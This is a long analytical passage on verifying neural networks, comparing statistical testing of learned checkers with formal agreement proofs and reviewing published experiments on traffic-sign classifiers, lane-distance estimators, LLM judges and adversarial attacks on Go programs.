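Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian argument. An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failing should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. An observer who wants even odds that the program will survive a billion hours has to watch it run without failure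 for a billion hours, or start with a strong belief that it is reliable. In one of their examples, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only 1,000, must more or less believe before testing that the program meets that target.

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

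A proof could be the source of the strong belief. Butler and Finelli conclude that, at these levels, the choice between formal verification and redundant software must rest on extrapolation or "nonexperimental reasoning". If the specification is a formula that people accept, a proof can show that the program never violates it. That means a failure rate of exactly zero, which no amount of testing could show.

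A neural specification loses most of this advantage. The violation rate is still zero, but g's miss rate has to come from tests, and g is as hard to test as any other software. At 30 frames a second, one failure in a billion hours is about one in a hundred trillion frames, if each frame counts as a separate opportunity to fail. A developer would need about 300 trillion labelled random frames to limit g's miss rate to that level by testing. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but recognising stop signs in photographs is not obviously such a problem, and they added that no problem qualified at the time.

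### Reusing the evidence for the next system

Being able to keep g's test record while f changes gives the proof little advantage, because testing a new f requires no new labels. The developer can run every new version on the same 3,000 labelled frames and get the same limit of 0.1 per cent after a few minutes' computation. New labels aren't needed either if f also takes speed and steering angle as inputs, because a frame's label doesn't depend on them. A computer can test each labelled frame with thousands of combinations of the two.

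Stored frames give weaker assurance when they are reused. If a developer tests twelve versions on the same frames and wants 95 per cent confidence that none of the twelve limits is wrong, the limit for each rises from 0.1 to about 0.18 per cent (ln 240 divided by 3,000). The assurance is much weaker still if the developer uses the failures to guide training, because f can then learn the test frames themselves. Reuse doesn't weaken the limit on the miss rate of an input-only g, because that rate depends only on g and the road. The same limit applies to every f that passes the proof, however many versions the developer has tried.

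This is an advantage of having a checker, whether the developer uses it for proof or for testing. A developer can run an agreement test on fresh unlabelled frames for each new f and rely on the same record for g, which adds at most 3/m to the estimated failure rate. A checker is even more useful when the labels can't be shared. For example, a regulator might be unable to publish its photographs for privacy reasons but able to publish the weights of a detector it has tested on them.

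Output-judging checkers lack even this advantage, because their error rate depends on whose outputs they judge. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use such a checker rigorously to certify that a language model's failure rate is below some threshold, with a second language model as the judge. People label a small sample of the tested model's own answers, and comparing the judge's verdicts with these labels gives estimates of how often it flags bad answers and how often it flags good ones. The judge then labels a much larger sample, and the test allows for the uncertainty in both estimates.

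One of their settings has 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels, a failure-rate threshold of 25 per cent, and a permitted 5 per cent risk of wrongly certifying a model. Suppose that 25 of the 100 human-labelled answers are bad, and that the judge flags 90 per cent of bad answers and 10 per cent of good ones. The judge would then flag 30 per cent of the answers from a model with a failure rate of exactly 25 per cent. Because the judge's error rates are estimated from only 100 answers, their formula certifies a model only if the flagged share is below about 25.0 per cent. With unlimited judge labels, that limit would rise only to 25.1 per cent. A proof would provide complete knowledge of the judge's verdicts, but this makes almost no difference when the judge has been checked against only 100 human labels.

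An agreement proof makes it even harder to carry an error rate over from other systems. Suppose the judge caught 90 per cent of the bad answers from last year's model, and a proof now shows that it accepts every answer from this year's model. If this year's model has any failures, the judge misses all of them. The 90 per cent was measured on different failures, so it can't be used to bound how many the new model has. People have to label answers from the new model to find that out, and those labels bound its failure rate directly.

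Measurements of language-model judges suggest that the labelling problem is hard to avoid. *The RAT* (2026) studied systems that retrieve documents before answering, and used GPT-4o mini to judge both the retrieval and the final result. The judge passed many failures, and the study concluded that large numbers of such verdicts could not replace even a modest amount of human annotation. *Metric Match* (2026) notes that measuring a judge's reliability exactly requires people to label the whole dataset, which the judge was supposed to make unnecessary. It tries to reduce this work by choosing a representative subset for people to label.

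A judge can still reduce the need for human labels. Feng and colleagues prove that their method detects acceptable models more often than human labels alone when the judge is good enough. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds conditions in which a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than people alone could on a limited budget. However, the advantage is greatest when the rate being estimated is near 50 per cent, while safety cases usually concern rates near zero.

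### Rare inputs and deliberate attacks

A proof has a greater advantage over an agreement test on rare frames than on the averages compared so far. The test is likely to miss rare frames, whereas a proof covers every frame in the domain. Suppose an unusual arrangement of signs and scaffolding appears on one frame in ten million, and that g recognises the sign in it but f doesn't brake. An agreement test on a million frames has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no such frame. A proof would have been impossible, because f violates the specification there.

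But g's measured error rate is only an average. Suppose snow covers the sign in one frame in 100,000, and g misses the sign every time. A sample of 3,000 labelled frames has a 97 per cent chance of containing none of them, so g can easily pass its test. The proof only shows that f brakes when g outputs "yes", so it doesn't show that f brakes on any of the snowy frames. It rules out violations of the specification even in the rarest cases, but it doesn't show whether g is right in those cases.

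*AutoSpec* shows how an average can hide a specification that is wrong wherever it applies. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024) generate specifications from labelled data for a verification tool to check, because networks that perform well on average can behave unpredictably in the worst case. Each specification gives a range for every input and a range for the output, and a statistical certificate provides a lower bound on accuracy. With 50,000 samples, for example, a measured accuracy of 97 per cent certifies a true accuracy of at least 96.45 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

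That certificate depends on the number of samples and the chosen confidence level, not on how many inputs the specification covers. Because an input outside the specified range counts as correct, a specification that applies to one input in 200 and gives the wrong output every time is 99.5 per cent accurate by this measure. A network proved to satisfy it would be wrong on every input it covers. The certificate also relies on an inequality for specifications fixed before the sample is seen, but Jin and colleagues apply it to the same data that generated the specifications, so the certified figures may be too high.

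Reporting g's miss rate separately for snow, darkness and partly hidden signs would help, but each condition would need enough labels, and this would not help with conditions nobody has thought of. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes this approach to language-model judges, whose accuracy can vary across an evaluation set, by allowing different error rates for different groups of outputs.

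Average failure rates matter little when there is an attacker. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign is looking for a picture that makes the car drive on, even if such pictures are one in a billion on ordinary roads. Without a proof, the attacker needs a picture on which f fails. With a proof, the picture must also make g overlook the sign, because the proof rules out all other failures in the domain. An agreement test gives no comparable protection, since the attacker won't choose frames at random.

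How much harder the attack becomes depends on how easily g can be fooled. Xie and colleagues mention, when they introduce robustness, that tiny changes to a picture can completely change a network's answer. A specification network has no special protection against this. A developer could try to prove that g still outputs "yes" on every picture within a small distance of each labelled photograph of a stop sign. But the label already establishes the right answer for those pictures, so the developer could use the same tool to prove directly that f brakes on all of them. The argument for using g is strongest for pictures further from the labelled photographs, where there is the least evidence that its answers are correct.

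Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability varies considerably between users, and that nobody can reliably predict it for one environment from tests in another. If a manufacturer that has tested its cars in California starts selling them in Norway, the agreement proof still holds, because it never depended on how common each frame was. An agreement test would have to be repeated, though it needs only unlabelled Norwegian frames. With either method, the manufacturer also has to measure g's miss rate on Norwegian roads, which is the expensive part because it takes new labels.

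### What a failed proof is worth

A successful proof is only as useful as g is reliable, but a failed one can be useful even if g is poor, because a person can label the counterexample and find out which network is wrong. If the person sees a stop sign, f has made a dangerous mistake. If not, g has produced a false alarm. The same reasoning works for a checker that judges outputs, where a person decides whether the rejected output was bad.

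The solver can also find violations that testing would almost certainly miss. If one frame in a hundred million fails, an agreement test on a million frames has about a 1 per cent chance of including a failure, while a complete solver with enough time will find one however rare they are. But a counterexample doesn't show how common the failures are. It might be one of a handful of freak pictures or come from a region that the car drives through every day, and the developer needs an agreement test to tell which.

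Xie and colleagues tested how well an autoencoder keeps out counterexamples that are only noise, using networks that classify handwritten digits. One specification required a network's confidence to exceed a threshold whenever it chose a given digit. When the solver searched all possible inputs, it returned mostly random noise, and the researchers found no counterexample that resembled the dataset. After they added the autoencoder condition, the two counterexamples they print look much more like digits. This is a small, selected sample, but readers can judge the pictures themselves without trusting the autoencoder.

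The developer's next step should depend on what the person saw. If f was wrong, the developer can retrain it and try the proof again. If g was wrong, the developer has to correct g, because retraining f to satisfy the specification would teach the car to brake for shop awnings. The corrected g is a new network, so the developer has to test its miss rate again before a proof against it can support any limit on f.

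## What published proofs against learned specifications have established

A proof lowers the estimated failure rate only if it covers the inputs the system will receive and the checker recognises what it should. The published experiments show that solvers can complete proofs against a learned specification, at least when the networks are very small. They provide much less information about real pictures, and in one case the proofs probably succeeded only because the checker never output "yes".

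### Three properties of small classifiers

Xie and colleagues ran their 2022 experiments on two standard collections of labelled pictures. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark contains photographs of 43 kinds of sign, of which they used ten. For each collection they trained small networks and asked a solver to prove three properties:

- **Class property:** if g detects a particular digit or sign in a picture, f assigns the picture to that class.
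- **Confidence property:** if an autoencoder rebuilds a picture closely and f assigns the picture to a particular class, f's confidence exceeds a threshold. Confidence here is the score of the chosen class minus roughly the average score of the others.
- **Equivalence property:** f and another classifier, g, give outputs that differ by at most a small ε.

Only the class property uses g the way the stop-sign example does, as a detector that determines what is in the picture. In the confidence property, g is the autoencoder.

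| Property | Pictures | Inputs | Hidden layers of f | Hidden layers of g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Digits | 784 | 3 of 10 neurons | 3 of 10 neurons | Counterexamples, one timeout |
| Class | Traffic signs | 256 | 3 of 12 neurons | 3 of 5 neurons | Proved for every f |
| Confidence | Digits | 196 | 1 of 10 neurons | 1 of 10 neurons | Counterexamples |
| Confidence | Traffic signs | 256 | 1 of 10 neurons | 1 of 10 neurons | Counterexamples |
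| Equivalence | Digits | 784 | 3 of 20 neurons | 3 of 20 neurons | Counterexamples |
| Equivalence | Traffic signs | 256 | 3 of 35 neurons | 3 of 35 neurons | Counterexamples |

To keep the verification tractable, the researchers shrank the sign photographs to 16 by 16 pixels. With 256 inputs, the networks received one number per pixel, so they could not use colour. (The paper describes the equivalence property as a comparison between networks of different architecture, but it lists the same layer sizes for both.)

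The experiments consisted of 2,200 verification tasks. Each collection had ten tasks for the class property, one per class, and ten for the equivalence property, one per value of ε. The confidence property had 200, one for each combination of ten values of ε and twenty confidence thresholds. The researchers ran the full set five times, with newly trained networks each time, and allowed half an hour per task on a modest computer. The only proofs came from the 50 tasks for the traffic-sign class property.

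Xie and colleagues attribute the many counterexamples to having taken no steps during training to make the networks satisfy the properties. They showed, as they intended, that Marabou, an existing verification tool, could handle such queries after modest changes. They stress that they were not measuring how well their tool copes with large networks. The equivalence property was always likely to fail, since it requires two separately trained classifiers to give nearly the same scores even on random noise.

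### Fifty proofs that may be vacuous

The traffic-sign proofs are more surprising than the failures. The class property put no condition on the input, so each proof covered every possible picture, and nearly all possible pictures are static. If g outputs "yes" for a picture of static, f has to assign it to the same class, although neither network was trained to recognise static. On the digits, the solver found a disagreement in every task it finished, so it would be odd if all fifty pairs of traffic-sign networks agreed perfectly.

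One explanation is that g never outputs "yes", in which case the solver would report a proof for any f. Such a proof would be vacuous, meaning that it proves an "if A then B" property only because A never, or almost never, holds.

Xie and colleagues gave this explanation themselves. In the extended version of their paper, they wrote that they believed the low resolution of the pictures caused the classifiers to satisfy the property. In the version published at the IJCAI conference, they wrote that they believed the low resolution had made the property "vacuously true", because g did not detect the class. If they are right, the fifty proofs contain no information about f and would have succeeded even for a classifier that labelled every picture "no entry". All of f's failures would be missed failures, and the proofs would not lower the estimated failure rate.

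A detector like this can still have high overall accuracy in tests. If ten kinds of sign are equally common, a detector for one of them that always outputs "no" is right 90 per cent of the time. The share of pictures of its own sign for which it outputs "yes" would reveal the problem.

Neither version of the paper reports g's accuracy or how often it outputs "yes", so the explanation is unconfirmed. Xie and colleagues write that they have put the networks online, and anyone who has them could settle the matter with two checks. The first is to use the solver to find out whether any input makes g output "yes". This should be easy, because the traffic-sign detectors have only 15 hidden neurons and so at most 32,768 on-off combinations. If no input makes g output "yes", the proof is vacuous in the strict sense.

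The other check is to run g on the benchmark's test photographs. This is needed even if the solver finds an input, because g may accept very few inputs. In the toy networks from earlier, whose "images" are two numbers between 0 and 1, the checker's neuron, G, never exceeds 1, so a threshold of 1.1 would make the proof strictly vacuous. With a threshold of 0.99, the checker outputs "yes" only in a corner that covers 0.005 per cent of the domain. The solver would find an input there, but a car that braked only in that corner would still satisfy the specification. If the traffic-sign detector recognised 95 per cent of the test photographs of its sign, the proof would be substantial, because f would have to classify all the recognised photographs correctly, along with every other picture that g accepts.

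Without extra work, an agreement test would probably have exposed a detector that always outputs "no". Like the solver, the test would find no violations, but the tester can see how many pictures made g output "yes" and would easily notice a count of zero. A solver's report of "proved" doesn't include this count.

Zheng and colleagues recommend, among other things, checking whether specifications written by AI models are satisfiable. To detect a vacuous proof, an engineer has to apply that check to the "if" part of the specification alone. The whole sentence "if g outputs 'yes', brake" is satisfiable even when g is useless, because any picture on which g outputs "no" satisfies it.

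### What the autoencoder lets through

The autoencoder condition raises a similar problem. It made the counterexamples look more like digits, but part of this improvement follows from how the condition is defined. It admits a picture only if the autoencoder's output for that picture is within ε of the picture itself, so every counterexample must closely resemble something the autoencoder can produce.

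The condition may also exclude real digits. The autoencoder in the digit experiments compresses 196 pixels into ten neurons, then rebuilds the picture. A picture passes only if every rebuilt pixel is within ε of the original, with ε between 0.05 and 0.14. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one badly rebuilt pixel is enough to exclude an ordinary "7". Xie and colleagues do not report how many real digits passed. If few did, a proof of the confidence property would have covered few of the pictures that matter.

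Xie and colleagues describe these counterexamples as coming from the underlying distribution of the data "as captured by an autoencoder". That qualification is necessary, but it matters little when a developer can look at a counterexample and see that it resembles a digit. It matters much more after a successful proof, when there is no image to inspect and the autoencoder alone determines what the proof covers.

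### Proofs about pictures that a decoder draws

Two years earlier, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, had used a learned component to produce the pictures. They studied a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected 10,000 pictures in a driving simulator, each labelled with the car's distance from the marker and its angle to it. They cropped the pictures, turned them black and white, and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels.
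2. They trained a decoder, a network that takes a distance and an angle and outputs the picture a camera would record from that position.
3. They connected the decoder to the distance estimator, so that the combined network takes a position and outputs an estimated distance.
4. They divided the positions into a 20 by 20 grid and asked a solver to prove, for each cell, that the estimate is always within 0.25 metres of the distance given to the decoder.

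The solver proved the property in 218 of the 400 cells (55 per cent), found counterexamples in 56 (14 per cent) and could not decide the other 126 (32 per cent). The run took 208 hours, with up to five cells processed at a time. In another experiment, the lane marker could have a gap and the tolerance was 0.5 metres. The solver proved the property in 37 per cent of those cells, found counterexamples in 36 per cent and left 27 per cent undecided.

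This design has two advantages over a search through pixels. The solver works with two or three numbers instead of 256, and each counterexample includes a position. In the first experiment, for instance, some failures occurred about three metres from the marker with the car angled one way, and others close to the marker with the car angled the other way. A developer can collect more training pictures from those positions without first working out what a strange image represents.

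Serrano and colleagues state that the correctness they prove is "modulo the learned decoder". Within a proved cell, the estimator is accurate on all of the infinitely many images the decoder generates. But in the first experiment, the decoder generates only one image for each position, whereas a real camera could record many, depending on the light, the weather and the state of the paint.

Strictly speaking, the proof does not even cover the simulator's pictures, because it applies only to pictures the decoder produces. The decoder's last step is a sigmoid, whose output is always strictly between 0 and 1, so it never produces a completely black or completely white pixel. A black and white picture of a lane marker will normally have many such pixels, even after shrinking has blurred its edges. The decoder therefore cannot reproduce such a picture exactly, though the difference may be tiny.

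A further argument could carry the result over to a real picture. Suppose the car is at distance d, the camera records a picture x, and the decoder draws x′ for the same position. Then:

error on x ≤ error on x′ + difference between the estimates for x and x′.

In a proved cell, the error on x′ is below 0.25 metres. The study gives no limit on the other term, the difference between the estimates. Serrano and colleagues compared the simulator's pictures with the decoder's versions using a standard similarity index, on which identical pictures score 1, and got 0.823. That score cannot limit the difference between the estimates, because it measures overall similarity, and a few pixels might change the estimate a lot. They also measured it on the pictures they had used to train the decoder, which came from a simulator rather than a road.

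The decoder affects which answer counts as correct for a picture, as well as the picture itself. If it receives a distance of 2 metres, the specification treats 2 metres as the correct answer, whatever the decoder draws. Suppose it draws the marker where a camera would see it from 2.3 metres. An accurate estimator outputs 2.3, and the solver reports a false counterexample. An estimator that outputs 2.0 satisfies the specification but would be wrong by 0.3 metres on a matching real picture. Since Serrano and colleagues trained the decoder and the estimator on the same pictures, both might well make the same mistake.

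### Proofs about a camera with a known formula

A proof doesn't need a decoder if engineers know exactly how the camera turns a position into a picture. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) uses a simple invented scene that meets this condition. A straight road has a centre line and two side lines, all of fixed width and brightness, under a uniformly black sky. A camera at a fixed height can move up to about 2 metres to either side and turn up to 60 degrees. The brightness of each of the 1,024 pixels follows from simple geometry, using a ray traced from the pixel to the point on the road it shows. A network trained on 130,000 such pictures estimates the camera's position and angle.

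Yang and Rinard divided the possible positions into 960,000 small tiles. For each tile, they calculated the range of values each pixel could take, and a solver then found the highest and lowest estimates the network could give for any picture within those ranges. Comparing these estimates with the true positions in the tile gives an upper limit on the error. The calculation took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

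At the scale they suggest, the network's error in sideways position is never more than about 63 centimetres, and over 99 per cent of the tiled area it is below about 13 centimetres. The angle is never wrong by more than 7.13 degrees. Yang and Rinard also sampled several positions in each tile, and the worst sideways error they found was about 46 centimetres. The true maximum is therefore between 46 and 63 centimetres. The samples alone could not have ruled out an error of 2 metres somewhere between them, so the proof adds something that testing did not provide. (The 99 per cent refers to positions and angles, all weighted equally. It says nothing about how often a driver would be in them.)

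No trained network helps define correctness here. A reader who disputes the width of the lines or the brightness of the sky can correct those numbers and run the calculation again. The proof still doesn't apply to an ordinary photograph, but this is easier to detect. Although Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to tell whether their camera could have produced a given picture, a computer can quickly check whether the picture falls inside the pixel ranges of any tile. The sky pixels have to be exactly black, so a photograph with a pale cloud would fail, and a car could at least detect that the proof does not cover its camera's image.

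Yang and Rinard expect their method to work for problems with few variables and an imaging process that engineers can model precisely. Recognizing a stop sign on a real street doesn't qualify, because nobody has a formula for how weather, dirt, stickers and branches change the sign's appearance. A learned decoder can imitate this variation from examples, but then the proof again covers only the images the decoder generates.

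Solvers have improved considerably since 2020, and the 2026 work on emergency braking described earlier left no cell of its greyscale problem undecided. Undecided cells like those in the experiments by Serrano and colleagues are therefore not an inherent limit of the approach, but the gap between generated and real pictures remains.

### Requirements written in English

More recent work uses trained models to write the specification, but not in the proof. In *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026), a user types a requirement such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded" and supplies a photograph. A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the operation ("occlude"). Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a written description, draws a box around the beak. After the user approves the box, a program writes an ordinary specification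 about the pixels inside it, and an existing verification tool tries to prove that the specification holds. If the user rejects the box, the result is "unknown".

Two learned components, the language model and the object detector, therefore affect what gets proved. Both finish before the solver starts, and they produce only a short instruction and the coordinates of a box. In the stop-sign proof, by contrast, the specification includes g's output on every possible picture. A user can see whether a box contains a beak, but each proof that uses a box covers only altered versions of one photograph, because a box drawn for one bird can't be used for the next.

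Elboher and colleagues judged the accuracy of the translation by hand. The language models identified the object and the operation correctly in 85 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the dataset and the setting. Locating the object in bird photographs was much harder, and the detector's accuracy ranged from 23 to 55 per cent across four settings. At least one of the four settings succeeded in 83 per cent of cases, but a person would have to pick out the right box. Locating the object was always correct for a table of loan applicants, where "age" is a column.

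The user's approval is essential because, without it, nearly half the proofs in the best setting would concern the wrong part of the picture. For example, a classifier might provably ignore changes to a twig while its user believed the proof was about the beak. Elboher and colleagues say their framework gives access to verification tools "without sacrificing soundness or completeness". That is true of the query the tool receives, but nothing guarantees that the query matches what the user typed.

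In the paper's own example, the user asked for the bird to be "classified correctly", but the specification requires only that the classification stay the same when the beak is covered. The bird classifier is right on about 75 per cent of pictures. On the others, a successful proof would show that it keeps giving the wrong answer. Approving the box doesn't catch this, because the box can be perfect while the formula leaves out "correctly". A user who knows the right species could easily fix this by adding the label to the specification.

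Elboher and colleagues report how often the translation succeeded and show a counterexample for one photograph, but they don't report how many requirements the tool proved. They describe their evaluation as illustrative and leave a study with industrial users to future work. The paper therefore supports the claim that people can produce such specifications more easily, but gives little indication of how many useful proofs would follow.

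Proofs that keep the learned checker inside the formula are also hard to scale. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) discusses tools that turn trained networks and a property into one query for Marabou, as Xie and colleagues did, and argues that methods based on such solvers cannot scale to large networks and high-dimensional inputs. The annual verification competition includes a small query of this kind, with the discriminator described earlier. The competition compares verification tools, so a tool earns points for answering the query correctly even if the discriminator judges distances poorly.

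Zheng and colleagues would concentrate proofs on the parts of a machine whose correctness engineers can state exactly. In the design they favour, a trained controller drives the car until a monitor detects a violation of a safety constraint, and then a simpler, verified controller takes over. This suits a minimum-distance rule if the car's sensors can measure the distance reliably. It is less helpful with stop signs, because the monitor must again rely on a trained detector to identify a sign the car is about to pass.

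## Whether a small, narrow checker is easier to test and inspect

A defender of neural specifications can accept that an agreement proof depends on the checker, g, but argue that g deserves more trust than the system, f, because g is small and narrow. For example, finding stop signs is much simpler than driving. This argument contains three claims that often need separate evidence: g makes fewer mistakes than f, g takes less work to test, and a solver can analyse g more easily.

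### The cost of testing

The number of random tests needed for a given limit on the miss rate does not depend on the size of the network or the breadth of its task. Under the rule of three, 3,000 frames without a miss give a limit of 0.1 per cent, whether the network has 15 neurons or 15 billion. Similarly, a random poll of a thousand voters is about as precise for India as for Iceland.

Size does matter if a developer has no fresh test frames and must rely on the training data. Among K possible networks, some bad ones may fit n training frames perfectly by luck. The chance that at least one network with an error rate above p does so is at most K(1 − p)ⁿ, which limits the error rate to about (ln K + 3)/n. The traffic-sign detectors in Xie and colleagues' experiments had about 1,350 weights. At 32 bits per weight, ln K is about 30,000, so a limit of 0.1 per cent would take some 30 million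 training frames without an error. A network ten times as large would need ten times as many. With fresh test frames, 3,000 without an error would be enough for a network of either size.

A narrow task can have clearer labels. An annotator can usually tell within seconds whether a photograph contains a stop sign, but may need minutes and a lot of context to decide whether a car drove well. Testing g therefore takes less work than testing all of f's driving, but it requires no fewer labels than testing only f's response to stop signs.

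Yes-or-no questions don't always have clear answers, either. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 cases in which a judge has to decide whether an AI model's output meets one requirement, such as not quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The researchers discarded about 6 per cent of the original requirements as ambiguous or unverifiable, and two groups of annotators then labelled every remaining case independently. The groups agreed on 90.4 per cent. One group must be wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate was at least 4.8 per cent before the researchers settled the disputed cases. Labels with an error rate that high can't show that a checker is wrong only once in a thousand cases.

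A narrow task can also make the range of inputs easier to define, but only if somebody controls what the camera sees. Suppose a factory camera checks whether each bottle on a conveyor belt has a cap. The distance and lighting are fixed, so a tester can list the bottle types and cap colours and test every combination. A stop-sign detector has an equally narrow task, but its pictures come from the same roads as f's, with the same snow, glare and branches.

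### The accuracy of small specialists

A smaller checker can be less accurate, and the traffic-sign detectors with 15 hidden neurons may not have detected the signs at all. Larger specialized checkers can be much more accurate, and comparisons of language models that check answers give a rough idea of how much size affects accuracy.

In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models only to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. They compared them with general models on a benchmark of mathematics, science, knowledge and reasoning questions, and reported accuracy and the F1 score, which falls when a model accepts more wrong answers or rejects more right ones.

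| Model | Type | Parameters | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General | 7 billion | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | General | Not published | 81.1% | 69.8% |
| xVerify | Specialist | 0.5 billion | 79.8% | 70.0% |
| xVerify | Specialist | 8 billion | 80.8% | 70.4% |
| CompassVerifier | Specialist | 3 billion | 85.0% | 80.4% |
| CompassVerifier | Specialist | 7 billion | 87.5% | 83.4% |
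| CompassVerifier | Specialist | 32 billion | 90.8% | 87.7% |

The smallest CompassVerifier beat GPT-4.1, a large general model from April 2025, so specialised training can more than make up for small size on this task. Accuracy still rose with size among the CompassVerifier models, so a developer who chose the 3-billion-parameter version because it was easier to analyse would accept an error rate of 15 per cent instead of 9.

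The benchmark probably favours the specialist models. Liu and colleagues removed the answers on which several Qwen2.5 models agreed, then those on which DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict under different prompts. People labelled the disputed answers that remained, and the researchers put most of the valuable ones in the test set. The test set therefore consists largely of cases that are hard for general models. The researchers also excluded proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers with no clear tolerance.

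On the hard part of another group's benchmark, the 3-billion-parameter specialist still beat DeepSeek-V3, by 87.4 to 81.8 per cent. When every model used that benchmark's own prompt, the three sizes of CompassVerifier had F1 scores of 75.0, 73.3 and 74.3 per cent, so the larger models no longer had an advantage.

Matching an answer to a reference is an unusually narrow task because the checker receives the right answer. Peng and colleagues tested 18 general models without giving them the right answer. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to requirements that the output meets and those it breaks, so random guessing scores 50 per cent. On research reports averaging 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), a model with 9 billion parameters scored 88.1 per cent and the best model 94.7. On records of coding work averaging 49,400 tokens, the same small model scored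 71.6 per cent and the best model 89.4. Each case in both sets involved only one yes-or-no requirement, but the evidence in a coding record may be spread over dozens of steps. A short question evidently doesn't make a task narrow if the checker has to search a long record for the answer.

These scores are also much too low to support a safety argument on their own, and a checker with a good average score can still miss rare cases, even when its task is narrow.

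### Go programs that lost to weak opponents

The board game Go is a narrow task with fixed rules and a clear result. Two players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. KataGo, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, plays far better than any human. It learned mostly by playing against itself, and its training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor.

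In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. With less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It played Go badly in general and lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into building a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. Human experts learned this method and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

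KataGo's error resembles that of a detector missing a stop sign. An amateur can easily learn to see that the ring of stones is in danger, but KataGo does not detect this until it is too late. KataGo's strong play in ordinary games did not reveal the problem, presumably because such rings are rare in them.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to the training, and later versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*) then trained new adversaries against three kinds of repaired program. They measure search as the number of positions the program examines before each move.

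- **Added positions:** A new adversary won 91 per cent of games against KataGo's version of December 2023 at 512 positions per move. It used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. Another adversary used a larger ring and beat the version of May 2024 in 56 per cent of games, even at 65,536 positions per move.
- **Repeated attack and defence:** The researchers trained an adversary and a defender in turn for nine rounds. An adversary trained separately, with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, then won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent at 4,096.
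- **A different architecture:** The researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 65,536 positions per move, it lost 78 per cent of games to an adversary trained against it.

Defending against one fixed attack took little effort, but none of the repairs withstood a new attack. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, describes the same pattern in machine learning defences generally, where each defence responds to particular attacks and rarely resists others.

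A more recent design reduced the weakness further but may not have removed it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The adversary's measured chance of success fell from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so the result concerns an old adversary. The repaired versions of KataGo had also done well against an old adversary before a new one beat them.

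Researchers can check some Go networks against exact answers. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared networks with perfect play in two small games and concluded that superhuman play is not perfect. On a full-size board, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analysed 83 problems for which a program proved whether a group of stones could survive. Testers of a stop-sign detector have no such exact answers, only labelled photographs, and none of these photographs may reveal a new kind of error.

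The comparison with Go is limited because KataGo is neither small nor simple, and because its opponent can steer the game towards a weakness. On an ordinary road, nobody chooses the scenes to exploit a weakness in g, so random errors are the main concern and g's average miss rate is the right measure. That no longer holds if somebody puts stickers on signs, or if the developer retrains f on counterexamples until the proof succeeds. In those cases, the experience with Go is a strong reason not to assume that g has no serious blind spot just because its task is narrow and its test scores are good.

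### Proofs about the checker alone

Inspection could add something to testing, because an auditor might find a blind spot that no test had reached. But a separate checker g makes inspection easier only if the auditor can do something with g that they can't do with f. A solver that can complete the agreement proof already handles f and g in one query, so it can probably prove things about f alone too. A small g is still useful because it adds fewer on-off combinations to that query.

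Size is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to analyse. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, had a language model write the weights of small networks from plain-language rules, without any training. One network, with 31,298 weights, tests whether a 16-digit card number has a valid checksum. They proved it correct for all 10¹⁶ numbers in about a tenth of a second, because its internal sums could take only 145 states. Trained networks rarely have such a simple structure, and verifying them can be hard even when they are small.

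The same experiments show how much an exhaustive check can add to tests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed single weights and obtained 567 networks that were no longer exact. Random tests of 20,000 inputs missed 42 of them (7.4 per cent), while the proofs decided every case. Another network, which finds shortest paths, passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, but the proof showed that it gives wrong answers for distances above 4,096.

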